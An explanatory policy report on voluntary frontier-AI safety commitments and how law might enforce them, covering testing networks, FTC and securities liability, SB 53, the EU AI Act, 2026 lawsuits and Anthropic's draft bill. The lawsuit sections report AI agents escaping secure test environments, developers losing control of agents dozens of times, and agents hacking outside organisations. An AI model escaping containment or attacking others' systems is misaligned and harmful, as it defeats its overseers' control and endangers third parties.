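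A network of government institutes has been working on common testing methods since November 2024. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the network's first joint exercise, institutes from three members ran the same kinds of tests on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone could download. They found that small differences in method could change the results. Such a change can decide whether a model is over a threshold. For example, a team that gives a model ten attempts at each task will usually record a higher score than a team that gives it one.

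The Paris Call's common evaluation framework could help, since it is meant to build on existing frameworks. Private groups are also writing standards. Deutscher mentions one for AI safety audits that the start-up AIUC released in 2025, with input from AI companies and more than 250 executives at large American firms. Because business customers helped shape it, it may suit a bank buying an AI agent better than an auditor checking whether a model in training could escape.

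The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group that tries to develop common methods. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes guidance on how to test for dangerous capabilities, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. Faisal reported that the accord's signatories now plan to communicate with the government's SI Force through the forum.

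The Forum is an odd channel for the accord because its members and the accord's signatories don't match. In 2025, Microsoft and Amazon were members but Nvidia and xAI were not. Nvidia and xAI later signed the accord, and Microsoft and Amazon didn't. If the membership hasn't changed, two signatories would be relying on a group they don't belong to. The mismatch could also be useful, because if the signatories work out their safety standards inside the Forum, Microsoft and Amazon will help write them and may adopt them without signing the accord.

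The members of an industry group know more about frontier models than anyone else, but they may set weak standards because they have to meet them. If one of six members could not pass a strict test, it would argue for an easier one, and a group that works by consensus might give in. Government institutes are better placed to insist on the strict test, provided that developers keep giving them access.

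### The companies outside

A developer that stays out of an initiative can weaken it for everyone who joined. For example, a third company, C, might enter the market in the second game and skip its tests. If hospitals and banks will buy only when every model on the market has passed a test, they then buy nothing, and the extra $40 million disappears. A and B, which might both have tested willingly without C, are back in the prisoner's dilemma, where each earns more by skipping tests.

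Real markets are less fragile than this, because a hospital can choose a tested model and ignore an untested one. The comparison works better for accidents, because if one company's model causes a disaster, the public and lawmakers may blame the whole industry, including the companies that tested carefully. Some safety frameworks make the problem worse. For example, OpenAI has signed the commitments, but its framework has a clause on rivals' releases, so a decision by a company that hasn't signed could lead OpenAI to loosen its own rules.

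A company's absence weakens some initiatives more than others. The Paris Call is much weaker without Google and Meta, because a shared repository of test results is useful mainly for comparing the leading models, and incident alerts protect people only if the company that has the incident sends one. The absence of Microsoft and Amazon weakens the accord less because, although both build their own models, many of their customers use models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which signed it.

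Chinese developers are the largest gap in participation. None of those in the table has joined a 2026 initiative, and the Chinese government didn't sign in Paris. American and British testers usually can't test a Chinese model until its weights are public. Few Chinese companies would give an unreleased model to the US Commerce Department, and few American companies would give one to a Chinese ministry. When asked on the day of the accord about working with China, Trump replied, "Why would I want to do anything?" But the two countries had agreed the week before to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents, which could help them respond to an accident even if neither sees the other's tests.

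Companies may find it easier to join a common scheme if their governments join first. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 countries to ratify a global agreement on AI at their summit in Manchester in November 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement could cover nearly every company in the table. But it would need the support of the American president, who refused to sign a much weaker text in Paris.

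## What happens if a signatory breaks its word?

None of the three 2026 initiatives has a known penalty for companies that break their promises. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, as Duball reports. According to Thesis9, no organization checks whether companies follow the Dumfries House Principles.

Although the promise is voluntary, ordinary law applies if a company that breaks it has also misled a customer, an investor or a government, or if somebody gets hurt. Breaking the promise can then become expensive.

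### Promises to customers

On the day of the signing, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. He left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices and is probably the agency best placed to act on a broken promise.

Under the FTC's usual test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it could affect what they buy. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. Suppose a developer tells hospitals that an independent auditor has checked its controls, when it never hired one. A hospital that bought the model because of that claim has been misled about something material, so the FTC would have a fairly easy case.

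The FTC would have a much harder case if the developer signed the accord sincerely and dropped the audit three months later. A promise about the future isn't deceptive just because the company later changes its mind. The FTC would need to show that the developer never meant to keep the promise, or that it kept advertising the audit after dropping it. Vague wording also protects a company, because a promise to do whatever is "appropriate" can hardly mislead a customer.

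The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can obtain an order against further deception and seek a fine if the company breaks the order. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking privacy promises to its users, and Facebook settled without paying a fine. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

The day after the accord was signed, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The investigation began in the summer, concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts, and may include a request for information from METR (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks*). By mid-October the agency had demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from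 AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The FTC hasn't disclosed which conduct it is examining, so the case may or may not involve broken safety promises.

States have their own deception laws, some with fines for a first offence. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under one in June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports ten claims, including fraudulent misrepresentation and negligence, and a maximum penalty of $10,000 per violation. The total depends on how a court counts violations. If it treated each of 100,000 misled customers as a separate violation, the maximum would be $1 billion, but if it treated a whole advertising campaign as a single violation, the maximum would be $10,000.

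Florida's case may also involve a broken safety promise. Tokenfeed's *Florida sues OpenAI for building something that works too well* reports an allegation that OpenAI devoted 1% to 2% of its computing power to safety instead of the 20% it had promised. The promise, made in July 2023, covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, to be used over four years for research on controlling AI much smarter than people. If its computing power had since grown tenfold, OpenAI could have kept the promise in full with only 2% of the new total. A court would also have to decide whether ChatGPT's customers cared about the figure when they subscribed.

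### Statements to investors

Investors have a claim under American securities law if a company knowingly or recklessly makes a false statement that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they lose money as a result when the truth comes out. Buyers in a public share offering generally don't have to prove that the company knew a statement in the offering documents was false.

A lawsuit against Massey Energy, a coal company, shows how this can work for safety promises. In 2010 an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people. Shareholders sued, arguing that Massey had misled them by presenting itself as a leader in mine safety. Massey replied that such statements were too general for anyone to rely on, but a judge let the case go ahead. The shareholders settled for $265 million.

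An AI company would probably face little legal risk for telling investors that it takes its commitments seriously. The risk would be much greater if it said an auditor had approved its controls in January when the auditor had found them broken. The rules against fraud also cover private share sales, so a company can't avoid them by staying private.

Companies usually defend themselves by warning investors in advance. Anthropic's prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu, and an investor who read that would have little ground to complain later that the technology was dangerous. But a general warning doesn't excuse a false statement about a particular audit. Securities law also compensates only investors. If a company's model attacked a hospital, the hospital would need a different claim, and the company would owe its shareholders nothing under these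 rules if it had told them the truth.

### Government contracts

A government that buys AI can write a voluntary promise into the contract. If an agency required its supplier to maintain the accord's four layers, a supplier without an auditor would be in breach, and the agency could withhold payment or cancel the contract.

The False Claims Act adds a much heavier penalty. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a fine for each claim. The falsehood must be material to the government's decision to pay. If officials knew that the supplier had no auditor and paid anyway, the supplier could argue that the falsehood wasn't material.

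Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, paid $9 million in 2022 to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity terms in federal contracts. The former employee who brought the case received $2.61 million of the settlement. The prospect of a similar share would give an employee who knew that an AI company had skipped a test a reason to come forward. But the law would apply only if an agency had first put the promise to test in a contract, and the administration that negotiated the accord has generally preferred not to impose rules on these companies.

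### Negligence

Someone harmed by an AI system can sue the developer for negligence, but must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. A voluntary commitment mostly helps to show carelessness. If six leading developers have agreed that a careful company has its monitoring audited, and one of them doesn't do so, a lawyer can argue that it fell short of its own standard of care.

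A company that keeps its promise could still be held liable. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost the barges they were towing in a storm. Few tugs carried radios for this purpose at the time, but the court still held the owners responsible, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A court could similarly find that the accord's audit was too weak.

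A promise can sometimes create a legal duty. Under the doctrine of negligent undertaking, a company that takes on a task it should recognise as necessary to protect others may be liable for doing it carelessly, if the carelessness increases the danger or if somebody relied on the task being done. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes this claim alongside product liability and ordinary negligence. The doctrine fits an audit done carelessly better than one that never happened. If a developer told a power company that it was monitoring its agents, and the power company cut its own monitoring as a result, the power company would have a good argument for liability, and a stronger one than a stranger who had never heard of the accord.

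Keeping a joint promise also carries a legal risk. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes a suit in which plaintiffs allege that the four companies illegally coordinated a slowdown in AI development and made subscriptions less valuable as a result. Antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to offer customers less. An agreement to delay models is closer to what the law forbids than an agreement to hire auditors, which seems fairly safe. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation, which would be one way to slow down without a private agreement.

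### Laws that turn promises into duties

California, New York and the European Union have written parts of the voluntary commitments into law. In California and New York, the main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's main safety duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

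| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the company publish? | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework, much as in California | A summary of its training data; most safety documents go to the authorities |
| Must it test? | It must assess catastrophic risks and follow its own framework | Much as in California | Yes, including tests that simulate attacks |
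| When must it report serious incidents? | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Who enforces the law? | The state attorney general | The state attorney general, with a new oversight office | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
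| Is it in force in December 2026? | Yes, since January 2026 | No, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yes; duties since August 2025 and fines since August 2026 |

SB 53 makes a company's own promises binding instead of listing required tests. If a company's framework promises an outside test before every launch and the company skips one, the attorney general can seek a penalty without showing that any customer was misled. The company also may not make materially false statements about following its framework. The dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers is about this duty.

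A signatory could therefore give the White House accord legal force in California by writing the accord's audit into its published framework. But it has a reason not to, because the audit stays voluntary if the framework leaves it out.

SB 53's definition of an incident is narrow too. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model counts if it gets around the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Even a large break-in might not have to be reported if it only exposes data.

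The EU's AI Act goes further because it requires testing regardless of what a company has promised. The Code of Practice, which most of the large American developers have signed, fills in the details. It calls for outside evaluators in many cases and a safety report to the AI Office, and it gives a company two to 15 days to report an incident, depending on the harm. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act, but not simply for breaking the Code. A signatory that abandons the Code has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

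The Act may not cover everything that happens inside a laboratory. The AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organisations, but legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). This is probably because the Act mainly governs models that companies put on the European market, and the main model behind the Hugging Face attack was never for sale.

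### The lawsuits of November 2026

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, partly over broken assurances. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face informed it days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

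California is suing under its public nuisance law and its unfair competition law, which covers statements likely to deceive the public and allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The complaint's introduction describes assurances that OpenAI made on its own, rather than commitments it signed with other companies. This makes legal sense, because a specific claim about how a company runs its tests is easier to prove false than a joint promise full of qualifications. California could win the nuisance claim even if OpenAI had never made any assurances, by showing that OpenAI's testing unreasonably endangered the public.

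Four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business four days earlier. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). They also use California's unfair competition law, but Bot Mutiny lists five practices they consider unlawful, and breaking a voluntary commitment isn't one of them. The five include deploying systems that hack other people's computers and using AI to improve AI.

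The plaintiffs' evidence consists largely of incidents and the companies' own warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". A company that warns investors about a risk may therefore give evidence to people who want to shut it down. If courts accepted this argument, companies might become less candid, but if courts ignored such warnings, companies could avoid responsibility for a danger by announcing it. The remedy is also drastic, and the plaintiffs will have to persuade a judge that an ordinary business law lets a court halt an entire field.

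In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November, but an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company had paused training its most capable models after the filing and wouldn't resume until it had added safeguards. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a secure test environment again, so the lawsuit may not have been the main reason for the pause.

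### The argument over voluntary rules

Defenders of the accord agree that companies should act now, but they disagree about whether anything should follow. Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord "isn't the only thing we will ever do". David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu describes him as treating the accord as sufficient. These positions lead to different policies, because if the accord is a first step, somebody should be drafting the law that comes next.

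Speed is an advantage of the accord. The companies agreed on it within about a week, whereas the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could first fine a developer of general-purpose models in August 2026. But this comparison overstates the advantage, because agreeing on a text is quicker than carrying it out, and the companies got their first deadlines only in December. Laws can also be fairly quick, as with California's SB 53, which the governor signed in late September 2025 and which took effect three months later.

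Companies also know more than legislators about how their models work. This is a good reason to involve them in writing the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules should be voluntary. SB 53 lets each company design its own framework and then requires the company to follow it, and the EU consulted developers on its Code.

Flexibility is a better argument for voluntary commitments. A law that covers models above a fixed amount of computing power may miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently, and a test written into a statute in 2026 could be useless by 2028. But flexibility also allowed leading developers to drop their promises to pause. Legislators can get most of the benefit by setting the duty in law and letting a regulator update the tests, much as the EU has tried to do with its Code.

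Jensen Huang said at the White House, "There's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety." He may be right over several years, since customers won't buy systems they can't trust, but there is often a conflict in the week before a launch, because delay costs sales.

This pressure worries Harvard's Alex Pascal, who argues that a race is driving developers to make unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people". If one company skips a test and gains a lead, it keeps the profit, while most of the harm from an accident may fall on others. A binding rule can change that incentive, but only if the penalty is large enough. In the previous section's example of two rivals, a company that knew the other was testing could gain $25 million by skipping its own tests. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for a single violation wouldn't deter it. For a company with turnover of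 $40 billion, the maximum EU penalty is $1.2 billion, so even a one-in-twenty chance of paying it would cost $60 million on average.

Pascal is also right that liability would make companies bear more of the cost, but it works poorly for the worst disasters. A company worth $100 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage could pay for only a tenth of it, and paying damages can't undo deaths. In their complaint, the nonprofits cite a warning in Anthropic's November share filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. For harms on that scale, a rule that prevents a dangerous launch is better than a right to sue afterwards.

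Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the Dumfries House Principles but told the BBC that recent cyberattacks show companies can't go on acting as though they alone decide what happens. This objection would hold even if every company kept its promises, because the people exposed to the risk would still have had no say in how much of it was acceptable. Government control wouldn't necessarily be better. Officials restricted Anthropic's models in June without published rules, which gave the public little more say than before.

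### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would turn one of the accord's main voluntary promises into a legal duty by requiring outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. It also has provisions on company security, containment failures and AI that speeds up AI research. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, counts these as improvements on the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July.

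But under Anthropic's draft, the evaluators would certify themselves, without a licence or any official standard to meet. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. His reasoning is sound, because a law requiring audits gives even companies with no interest in safety a reason to buy them. The draft would also prevent the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for evaluators or deciding what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would require evaluators to have licences.

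Blocking a dangerous model would be difficult. If an evaluator discovered nine days before a model's release that it could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the Commerce Department would have to build its own case and take it to a federal court. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of releasing the model.

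Anthropic had some reason to want a court involved, since four months earlier the government had forced it to withdraw two models without going to court. A better draft could protect companies from arbitrary orders and still stop a dangerous release, for example by letting officials impose a short emergency block that expires unless a judge extends it.

Anthropic's draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same, but Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is now.

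Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the draft bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also said the draft didn't include everything Anthropic would like to see in law (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied that a company that circulates a bill shows what it is asking for. Legislators tend to bargain down from an industry's opening offer, so a safeguard missing from the first draft will be hard to add later.
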